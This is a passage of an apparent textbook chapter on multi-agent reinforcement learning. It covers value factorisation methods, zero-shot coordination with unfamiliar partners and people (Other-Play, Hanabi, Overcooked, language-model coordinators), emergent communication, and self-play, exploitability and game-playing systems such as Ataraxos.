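IGM also speeds up training. Q-learning needs the value of the best next joint action, and a direct search would have to try every combination of the agents' actions. Under IGM, each agent checks only its own actions, so ten agents with ten actions apiece need 100 checks in total.

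The simplest factorisation that satisfies IGM is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced it under the name VDN. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent's network gives a utility for the action it took, and the algorithm adds these up to get Q_tot.
2. The algorithm computes a target: the team's reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's highest utility at the next step.
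3. It adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared gap between Q_tot and the target.

No agent receives a reward of its own. If the team's reward tends to rise when agent 1 takes some action, the third step raises agent 1's utility for that action.

A sum can represent only contributions that don't depend on what the others do. In the lifting example without an energy cost, if the agents explore at random, the best additive fit gives each lift a value of 5:

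| Number of lifters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Additive fit** | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The agents would still correctly choose to lift, but wrong values can cause wrong decisions earlier. Albrecht and colleagues trained VDN on a two-step game in which agent 1 first decides which of two payoff tables the team will play. The best outcome is 9 in the first table and 10 in the second. VDN's estimate for the second was only about 7.6, because a sum of the agents' individual values can't match that table's payoffs, so agent 1 chose the first.

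QMIX got that game right. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes the utilities as inputs and produces Q_tot. They require only that raising an agent's utility never lowers Q_tot:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

If this holds, each agent can maximise its own utility without lowering the joint value. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates those weights from the full state. Q_tot can therefore depend on the state in any way, but it never decreases when an agent's utility increases. Developers can discard both networks after training.

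QMIX can represent the lifting reward exactly, because another lift never hurts. It can't represent a reward where an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The two drivers are one example, since left is better for one only if the other also keeps left. The lifting task with an energy cost is another, because a lift helps when one teammate is lifting and hurts when two are. Partial observation also limits QMIX, because an agent that can't distinguish two states has the same utilities in both, even if its best action differs.

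### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's 1998 study of cooperative learners used a game in which these limits are expensive. Both agents receive the reward in the table:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but, as in the stag hunt, learners start out with partners who act more or less at random. Against such a partner, agent 1's three actions earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, and agent 2's three actions earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore choose action 3 and get 5. In this mistake, known as relative overgeneralisation, agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions to one that is excellent with the right partner action. Action 1 is agent 1's best choice only if agent 2 picks action 1 more than 61% of the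 time, assuming agent 2 splits its remaining choices evenly.

An additive fit makes the same mistake. With data from random play, the best fit for each cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average, which is −3.44:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | −9.22 | −10.56 | 0.78 |
| **Action 2** | −8.56 | −9.89 | 1.44 |
| **Action 3** | −1.22 | −2.56 | 8.78 |

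The fit gives the best joint action a value of −9.22 and the safe one a value of 8.78. Training on all the agents' data together doesn't help here, because a sum can't represent that action 1 is good only if the partner also takes it.

Some learners get further than 5. If agent 2 keeps to action 3, agent 1 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to action 2, and agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. They get stuck there because reaching 11 requires both agents to switch to action 1 at once, and if only one switches, the reward is −30. When Albrecht and colleagues ran the game with the agents' roles swapped, VDN ended at 5, QMIX at 6, and an actor-critic method with a centralised critic at 7. VDN and QMIX explored at random throughout training, so their data kept favouring the safe actions.

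### Beyond monotonic mixing

QPLEX can represent the climbing game. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, split each value into two parts: the value of the best available action, and an advantage that is 0 for the best action and normally negative for the rest. IGM restricts only the advantages. QPLEX combines them as

Q_tot(h, a) = Σ Vᵢ(h) + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(h, aᵢ), with every λᵢ > 0

The weights λᵢ can differ between joint actions. In the climbing game, suppose the Vᵢ add up to 11 and each agent's advantage is 0 for action 1 and −1 for the other two. If only agent 1 switches to action 2, a weight of 41 gives 11 − 41 = −30. If both switch to action 2, weights of 2 give 11 − 2 − 2 = 7. Suitable weights also produce every other payoff, and action 1 remains each agent's best choice.

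Wang and colleagues proved that QPLEX can represent every value function that satisfies IGM, given large enough networks. But some team problems don't satisfy IGM. The two drivers have two equally good outcomes, both left and both right, so each driver's utilities for left and right would have to tie. Left–right would then also count as optimal under IGM, although it earns 0. A slight preference for one side removes the problem.

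Other methods loosen the restrictions. QTRAN trains an unrestricted joint value and uses penalties to push the utilities towards satisfying IGM, and it reached 11 in the climbing game. Weighted QMIX puts more weight on fitting promising joint actions. On a similar game with penalties of −12, Wang and colleagues found that QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX all learned the best joint action, while VDN and QMIX did not. All the methods trained on data covering every joint action equally, so the test measured what they can represent, not whether they would explore enough to find the best joint action.

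### Results on the StarCraft benchmarks

Rashid and colleagues also introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which became the standard test for these methods. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Battles range from three units against five to two large units against a swarm of 64. QMIX learned faster and performed better than independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA, especially on harder maps and with mixed unit types. Albrecht and colleagues caution that some of QMIX's performance may come from implementation choices that would also work in other algorithms, such as using one network for all agents.

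Wang and colleagues compared QPLEX with six other factorisation methods on 17 battles with 2 to 27 agents, running each method six times. QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over the battles, was at least 10 percentage points higher than any other method's. QTRAN did worst, despite its success in the small games, and weighted QMIX did about as well as ordinary QMIX. A method that can represent the right values can therefore still fail if its training procedure can't find them. Wang and colleagues used a small version of QPLEX's weighting network for StarCraft because larger ones were harder to train.

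SMAC is seriously flawed as a test of coordination because each battle starts with the same units in the same places, so agents can memorise a sequence of moves. Ellis and colleagues, who introduced SMACv2 in 2022, showed that policies given only the current time step number, and no information about the battle, can still win a fair share of games on many maps. SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions, then tests agents on combinations they haven't met. QMIX and QPLEX's scores on SMAC don't show how well either would do on SMACv2.

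The benchmarks also don't establish that teams need explicit credit assignment. IPPO doesn't divide credit, yet it did well in most of the TABX battles. Credit assignment may matter more in much larger teams, where teammates add more noise. *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, June 2026), a survey, still describes critical open problems in both kinds of scaling.

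### Idle agents and undeserved credit

Sunehag and colleagues observed what they call the "lazy agent" problem in two-agent grid-world tasks. In one task, Fetch, the team earned 3 points for each item an agent picked up and 5 for each it delivered. A central controller trained on both agents' observations learned to use only one agent. Once one agent has become useful, the other's clumsy exploration gets in its way and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to keep still.

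Better credit assignment alone won't necessarily fix this. Suppose one robot delivers 10 items alone, two trained robots could deliver 18, and a beginner's wandering reduces the total to 7. The beginner's difference reward is −3, which accurately measures its current effect on the team but discourages the practice it needs. VDN had the same problem on the Fetch map with a single narrow corridor when each agent had its own network. When the agents shared a network that also received a label for each agent's role, they learned the task perfectly. Sharing let the other agent use what the active agent had learned. But it caused problems in a task where one agent's actions were worth ten times as many points as the other's.

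Idleness can also be harmless, or even optimal. If two agents reliably lift the crate, a third adds nothing, and it should stay out if the reward penalizes energy use. But it may then never learn to lift, leaving it unable to step in when a teammate breaks down. This risk follows from the learning signal, but Sunehag and colleagues did not test it.

A free-rider, unlike an agent that is merely idle, benefits from leaving the work to others. An agent whose only reward is the team's can't benefit this way, since it bears the full loss when the team does worse. But if each lifter loses 1 from its own reward for the energy it uses, an agent with two lifting teammates gets 10 by staying idle and 9 by helping. If the team also divides the 10 equally among 20 members, each share is 0.5, so no agent gains by lifting, even when the team would fail without its help. This conclusion, too, comes from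 the payoffs, not from an experiment with trained agents.

The opposite error is to reward an agent that only appears to contribute. In the lifting task with a shared energy cost, an additive fit to random play values each lift at 4, because lifting helps on average when teammates act at random. All three agents would therefore lift, and the third would reduce the team's reward from 8 to 7 while getting as much credit as the others. An error in a learned critic could have a similar effect in COMA, since agents learn to favour actions the critic overvalues.

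Developers can't reliably tell from the utilities which agents are contributing. Adding 100 to all of one agent's utilities and subtracting 100 from all of another's doesn't change VDN's sum or any agent's choices. Developers can test contributions more directly by disabling an agent and measuring the drop in reward, but they have to disable groups as well as individuals. If all three agents lift the crate without an energy cost, removing any one doesn't change the reward, but removing any two reduces it from 10 to 0.

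## Working with unfamiliar partners, and learning to communicate

A team can earn a perfect score in training and still fail as soon as one member is replaced. In the two-driver game, a pair of agents that train together will settle on left or on right, and either choice earns them 10. A second pair, trained separately, may settle on the other side. If an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, they have an even chance of choosing different sides and earning nothing.

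A convention is an arbitrary choice that becomes valuable once partners share it. In self-play, where an agent trains alongside copies of itself, conventions and real skill both raise the reward, so the training score can't separate them. Researchers use cross-play instead, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If π and ρ are joint policies from two runs and J is the expected return, the cross-play score is

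½ ( J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) )

Agents that score far below their self-play score J(π₁, π₂) when paired with unfamiliar partners depend on conventions those partners haven't learned. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a new partner without joint practice or prior agreement.

### The lever game and Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1.0. Separate training runs often settle on different levers, so agents from different runs average only about 0.11 when paired. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one a stranger can single out, but self-play steers them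 away from it because its reward is lower.

Other-Play changes the training objective. The agent maximises its average return with a partner whose policy has been randomly relabelled:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Each φ is a symmetry, meaning a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries are the ways of shuffling the nine identical levers. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its partner pulls the same lever one time in nine, so the agent earns 0.11 on average. No shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so an agent that always pulls that lever earns 0.9 every time.

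Relabelling both agents in the same way never changes their return. Relabelling only agent 2 at random therefore gives the same average return as relabelling each agent independently, which is what happens when separate runs break ties at random. A developer can optimise an agent for play with strangers within a single training run. Hu and colleagues proved that an agent whose partner uses Other-Play can't do better with any other learning rule. The proof assumes that the levers have no meaningful labels. If one were painted red, people might all pick it.

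### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards of each colour in order. A perfect score is 25, and the third wrong play ends the game. Players can spend hint tokens to point out a partner's cards of one colour or number. Because these tokens are limited, players benefit from giving hints extra meanings.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. In some versions, the agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

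| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, although agents from different runs of the first method could barely play with one another. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each agent in every training game, so a code tied to one colour stops working. Some codes survive because they don't depend on a particular colour. One agent trained this way used *any* colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

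Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so doing well in that kind of cross-play had not made it a good partner for people.

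Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead trained a sequence of agents, each learning to respond to the previous one, and got competitive results by training the whole sequence at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the Other-Play objective but learns a broader class of transformations, which only have to preserve the expected return.

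### Overcooked with human partners

Self-play produces strong opponents in two-player zero-sum games, where a human mistake can only help the agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show that a human mistake can hurt the agent when the two must cooperate. In their competitive example, an agent that plans for the worst case expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human errs. In their cooperative example, the agent expects the human to follow the best joint plan, worth 8, and gets 1 when the human doesn't.

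The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup for a shared reward of 20. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to cooperate with that network. Sixty people each played with this agent, one trained by self-play, or one from a population that had trained together.

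The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people adapted to the other agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

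### More varied partners and kitchens

Human recordings are expensive, so many researchers simulate a range of partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains self-play agents from different seeds, saves copies at several stages of training, and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. The early copies simulate less skilled partners. However, this only prepares the new agent for behaviour that its training partners show. In a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, a human might want to make tomato soup, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent that ruined such soups by adding onions. Its training partners had all pursued the highest score, so none of them had preferred tomatoes.

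Developers can also push the simulated partners towards different conventions, as in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the resulting agent was the only one to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play but changed the kitchen in every game. The agent can't memorise a route, so it must learn habits that work widely, such as staying out of the way. With 80 human participants, it outscored Fictitious Co-Play in two kitchens it had never seen, even though Fictitious Co-Play had trained in them. It scored below E3T, which adds randomness to the training partner and had also trained in those kitchens. Participants nevertheless preferred the new agent, which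 collided with them least. On 100 new layouts, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero.

The best recent result with people in *Overcooked* comes from varying both partners and kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained a small population of agents across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population, also across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state, which depends partly on what its partner does. It was tested with 73 participants in the same two kitchens as before, neither of which it had trained in. It scored significantly higher than five other methods, including those of the 2023 and 2025 studies, and participants rated it the most adaptable. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports good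 results with people, using virtual environments in which some states are blocked.

These studies used small kitchens that both players could see in full. Training with a population of partners has worked less well when information is hidden. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like Hanabi bots from 101,096 two-player games between people. A Fictitious Co-Play agent with 144 training partners averaged 14.01 points with these bots, and Other-Play averaged 13.91. Off-Belief Learning reached 21.04 without human data. An agent trained this way interprets its partner's moves as if a fixed reference policy, such as random play, had chosen them, so at first a hint conveys only what it literally reveals about the cards. The method needs a simulator that can replay the game under that assumption.

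### What cross-play can miss

Testing with human-like bots is a form of ad hoc teamwork, in which the partner may have learned in any way. Researchers in zero-shot coordination usually make the easier assumption that both developers agreed on a training method, and they test by pairing agents trained from different seeds of one program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents from separately written programs would do worse together. They created 11 working variants of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative card game with a memory element. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from others, so in this case different seeds were an adequate substitute for different programs.

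They are a poor substitute for people. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, ran several kinds of Hanabi agent with the human-like bots and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that hobbyists built to follow a published set of human conventions:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
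| IPPO with extra randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Extra randomness raised IPPO's cross-play score by almost nine points, to near perfection, but lowered its score with the human-like bots. All the runs had probably converged on the same habits, which people don't share. A high cross-play score therefore doesn't show that an agent can work with outsiders, though a low one is a clear warning. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold for real people, and describes a planned test with 100 participants.

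Separately trained agents can also clash over human conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 driving agent on American rules and another on Indian rules, and the two clashed. Other-Play wouldn't solve this, because local law makes one convention correct. The agents need to identify which rule applies, and they may not have time to communicate about it when an ambulance approaches.

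### Language models as partners

The last two rows of the Hanabi table come from Chirra and colleagues, who instead asked language models to write a policy as an ordinary program. Each model had two hours to write code, test it in self-play and revise it, with instructions to make it work with independently written partners. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

Another test used Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game. In one layout, partners have to form a convention during play. Self-play agents scored 194 with themselves and −30 in cross-play, and Other-Play agents scored 175 and −11. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. Programs written by different leading models also worked together. Shared training data may have helped, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the benchmark's six layouts, and the models' programs also did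 well on two new layouts.

The instructions affected the results. When the researchers asked only for a high self-play score, more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. In Hanabi, the programs scored below trained networks in self-play, so the researchers also trained a network in self-play with an added incentive to copy a program's moves. This hybrid scored best with both kinds of bot. None of these tests included live human partners.

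Unfamiliar partners can fail to coordinate even in a much simpler game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. With no agreed code, Bob can only guess what the light means, so using it earns 0 on average. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless decided that "on" meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided it meant dog, and each called its own choice natural.

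Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up reward for certainty far less often than GPT-5.2. Self-play testing wouldn't expose the mistake, because any code works perfectly with a copy of itself. Giving both models the same short statement of general coordination principles led pairs to take the safe 5 consistently.

### Learning what to say

Agents that train together can invent a code, which can be very valuable under partial observation. In the three-step tiger problem, tapping on the wall to report each sound would raise the agents' average total reward from 5.19 to 13.0.

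An agent can learn to tap by treating a tap as one more action, but then it has to work out from the team's later reward whether the tap helped. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), which Foerster, Assael and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives it a more direct signal. During training, agent 1's network outputs a message m as a real number, and agent 2's network takes m as an input. If L is the error in agent 2's value estimate and θ₁ are agent 1's parameters, the chain rule gives

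∂L/∂θ₁ = (∂L/∂m) × (∂m/∂θ₁)

Agent 1 learns from the first factor how a slightly different message would have changed agent 2's error. DIAL adds noise to the messages during training, which pushes their values far apart, so the agents can round each message to a single bit after training.

In CommNet, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in the same year, agents share their networks' internal activations. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' activation vectors, uses it to update its own, and may repeat this several times before acting. Averaging lets the team change size, but it prevents agents from telling who sent what. CommNet's messages also remain lists of real numbers after training.

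Neither method gives the agents a reason to use a code that anyone else can read. If the sender and receiver both swap the meanings of two symbols, the reward stays the same. With ten symbols for ten meanings, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, equally good codes.

A mismatch can be worse than silence. Suppose one tiger agent taps for "left" and its new partner taps for "right", so each reverses everything the other reports. After two rounds of listening, they have heard the tiger on the correct side equally often with probability 0.5875. The reports then cancel out and both listen again. Otherwise they reach opposite conclusions and open different doors. Their average total is

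−4 + 0.5875 × (−2) + 0.4125 × (−100) = −46.4

They would have earned 5.19 by ignoring the taps.

### Drift away from human language

Agents that start with human words can still change what the words mean. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to say that the partner's newest card was playable. No human partner would have understood the message.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to improve their bargaining over books, hats and balls. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one fixed as a model of human negotiators. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German. They rewarded only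 the German, which improved while the intermediate English got worse, because the second agent had learned to understand the first one's broken English. Rewarding the first agent for fluent English that also matched a picture reduced the drift.

Conventions drift in the same way among Hanabi players. Dizdarević and colleagues found that training an imitator of human players further with unrestricted self-play made it weak or incompatible with people, so they penalised departures from the imitator's choices. The two-player bots trained this way still predicted 63% of human moves in unseen games, compared with 66% and 71% for the original imitators. They scored zero in at most 0.1% of self-play games, down from between 11% and 18%.

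## Competition: self-play, populations and exploitable winners

Agents trained to cooperate through self-play can depend on conventions that new partners don't share. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with an equilibrium policy doesn't have this weakness, because it earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. But ordinary self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version, may never reach an equilibrium.

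In self-play, an agent can beat its previous version every time without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, if the current version always plays rock, the next one learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. A chart of each version's results against its predecessor would look like steady progress, yet after three updates the agent is back where it started. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that in games where players have private information or move simultaneously, this kind of cycling can leave self-play with a policy that is as exploitable as possible.

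### Exploitability and win rates

Suppose an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a fifth, so it scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a round on average. An opponent that always plays rock would score 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and one that always plays scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper is the best response, and since the game has a value of 0, the agent's policy has an exploitability of 0.3. If the agent always played rock, its exploitability would be 1, and if it played all three with equal probability, its exploitability would be 0.

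Many games favour whoever moves first, so Rudolph and colleagues average over both seats:

exploitability = ½ ( max over π₁′ of U₁(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of U₁(π₁, π₂′) )

The first term is the payoff to a best response in seat 1, and the second is agent 1's payoff against a best response in seat 2. Subtracting cancels the first mover's advantage, which can be large. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's moves, the first player earns 0.67 on average at equilibrium.

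A win rate is an average over whichever opponents the tester chose, while exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the policy. The policy above earns 0.2 a round against an opponent that always plays scissors and 0.1 against one that always plays rock, so it would look strong in a tournament with only those two. The gap between win rate and exploitability can be much wider in a long game. A program might play perfectly except in one rare type of position, where it always loses. If ordinary opponents reach such a position once in 10,000 games, the flaw lowers the program's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent that can force the position wins every game.

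Computing exploitability exactly means finding a best response in the whole game, which is impossible in a game as large as Go. Researchers instead train an opponent to beat the policy. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this method to test Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents earned about 1.0 a round against an early version of Solly and less against later ones.

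### Fictitious play and double oracle

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, computes a best response in each round to the average of all the agent's earlier policies, rather than only to the latest one. If it starts with rock and breaks ties in favour of the action not just played, its first twelve policies are rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. Their average plays rock 33% of the time, paper 42% and scissors 25%, and a best response to it scores an average of only 1/12 per game. The twelfth policy on its own always plays paper, so it loses every game to scissors.

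In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average of an agent's past policies approaches zero. To play this average in a longer game, the agent picks one of its past policies at random at the start and follows it to the end. In this example, exploitability after t rounds is exactly 1/t, but in other games it can fall much more slowly. With neural networks, each round also requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem.

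Double oracle solves a sequence of small games:

1. Each player starts with a few policies.
2. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the restricted game in which players may use only those policies.
3. Each player adds a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, chosen from all the policies in the full game.
4. The process repeats until neither player can find an improvement.

In rock-paper-scissors, the double oracle algorithm starts with rock, adds paper, then adds scissors, and ends by playing all three with equal probability. It reaches a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every policy first. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it must do so in rock-paper-scissors, because the only equilibrium uses all three actions. The algorithm saves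 work in games whose equilibria need only a few of the available policies.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues extended double oracle to large games with policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The strategies in the restricted game are trained neural networks, and a table records their payoffs against each other. In each round, PSRO plays the networks against each other to estimate the missing payoffs, and then a meta-solver chooses a mixture of networks for each player. Reinforcement learning trains a new network against opponents drawn from the mixture, and the new network is added to the table.

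The algorithm becomes fictitious play if the meta-solver weights every past opponent equally, and double oracle if it uses an equilibrium mixture. Lanctot and colleagues preferred mixtures that give every network at least a small probability, because an agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture may never see large parts of the game.

PSRO's convergence guarantee comes from double oracle, so it holds only if training finds true best responses and, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) stresses, only in two-player zero-sum games. In addition to the training itself, filling the payoff table takes much more computation as the number of players grows. With 20 networks per player, the table has 400 entries for two players and 3.2 million for five.

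### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007, uses no-regret learning instead of computing best responses. When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. A simple no-regret rule is regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. If an agent plays rock in the first round and loses to paper, it earns −1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so their regrets are 1 and 2. In the next round, the agent plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

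In poker, one decision leads to another, and each player sees only some of the cards. CFR therefore runs a separate regret-matching rule at every information set. Each iteration has four steps:

1. At every information set, calculate what each action would earn under the current policies.
2. Weight the result by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would allow the game to get there, leaving out the agent's own choices.
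3. Add the weighted regrets to the running totals and update the policies.
4. Add the current policies to a running average.

The second step gives the method its name. Suppose the agent currently always folds a certain hand. If its own choices counted towards the weight, every decision it would face after not folding would have zero weight, and the agent would never learn how to play that hand.

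CFR generally needs fewer iterations than fictitious play or double oracle, but each iteration of its basic form goes through the whole game tree. Versions that learn from sampled games may have to divide each result by the probability of the moves that led to it. After ten moves with a probability of 0.1 each, this division multiplies the result by ten billion. Rudolph and colleagues explain that neural networks learn poorly from such noisy data. A newer method, ESCHER, avoids the division but has to collect data with uniformly random moves, which makes it hard to cover the situations that matter.

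As with other no-regret learners, CFR's guarantee doesn't cover the last policy from training. The same is true of fictitious play and double oracle.

### Game-playing systems

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the strategy game *StarCraft II* in 2019. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recounts how AlphaStar learned first from human games and then in a "league" of agents. Some of these agents trained only to find weaknesses in others. That year, OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, also beat the reigning world champions at *Dota 2*.

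Programs based on CFR had already beaten professionals at two-player poker. But a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible private hands, whereas in the board game Stratego each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind's DeepNash reached human-expert level at Stratego in 2022. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it did so without searching ahead, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the Gravon games site.

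Ataraxos is the first superhuman Stratego program. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game match between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the compute for the reinforcement learning run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's.

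Ataraxos learns by self-play with a damping term that stops the cycling. The underlying update, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the policy π that maximises

E{ q(a) } − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the value of action a, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term pulls the new policy towards a fixed reference ρ, such as uniform random play, and the third keeps it close to the current policy πₜ. A smaller η means smaller steps.

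A simplified version for matching pennies shows how the two terms work together. As before, x and y measure how far each agent is from even odds. Adding a pull of strength α towards even odds to the plain gradient steps gives

x ← x + η(y − αx)  y ← y − η(x + αy)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − ηα)² + η². With η = 0.1 and no pull, the agents spiral outwards, as they did under plain gradients. With α = 0.2 the factor is 0.970, and after 100 steps the distance is 22% of its initial value. In most games the equilibrium isn't at the reference policy, so α has to shrink during training or the pull will keep the agents away from it. But with α = 0.02 and η still at 0.1, the factor is 1.006 and the agents spiral outwards again. Reducing η to 0.01 brings the factor below 1.

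Ataraxos follows this schedule, starting training with a strong pull and large updates and reducing both later. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too quickly made the policy less random and often easy to exploit. During play, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program simulates possible continuations before each move.

The match gave Niemeijer some chance to find weaknesses. He had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win. But 20 games against one expert can't rule out a weakness that a trained attacker would find, and Sokota and colleagues give no exploitability figure for Stratego.

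Rudolph and colleagues did measure exploitability, in five smaller games with 6 to 27 million information sets each. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared three general-purpose policy gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, with specialised methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, and with the algorithm behind DeepNash. None of the specialised methods outperformed the general-purpose ones, and those based on double oracle and CFR mostly did much worse. Earlier studies may have undervalued PPO because they gave it too little incentive to stay random in these games.

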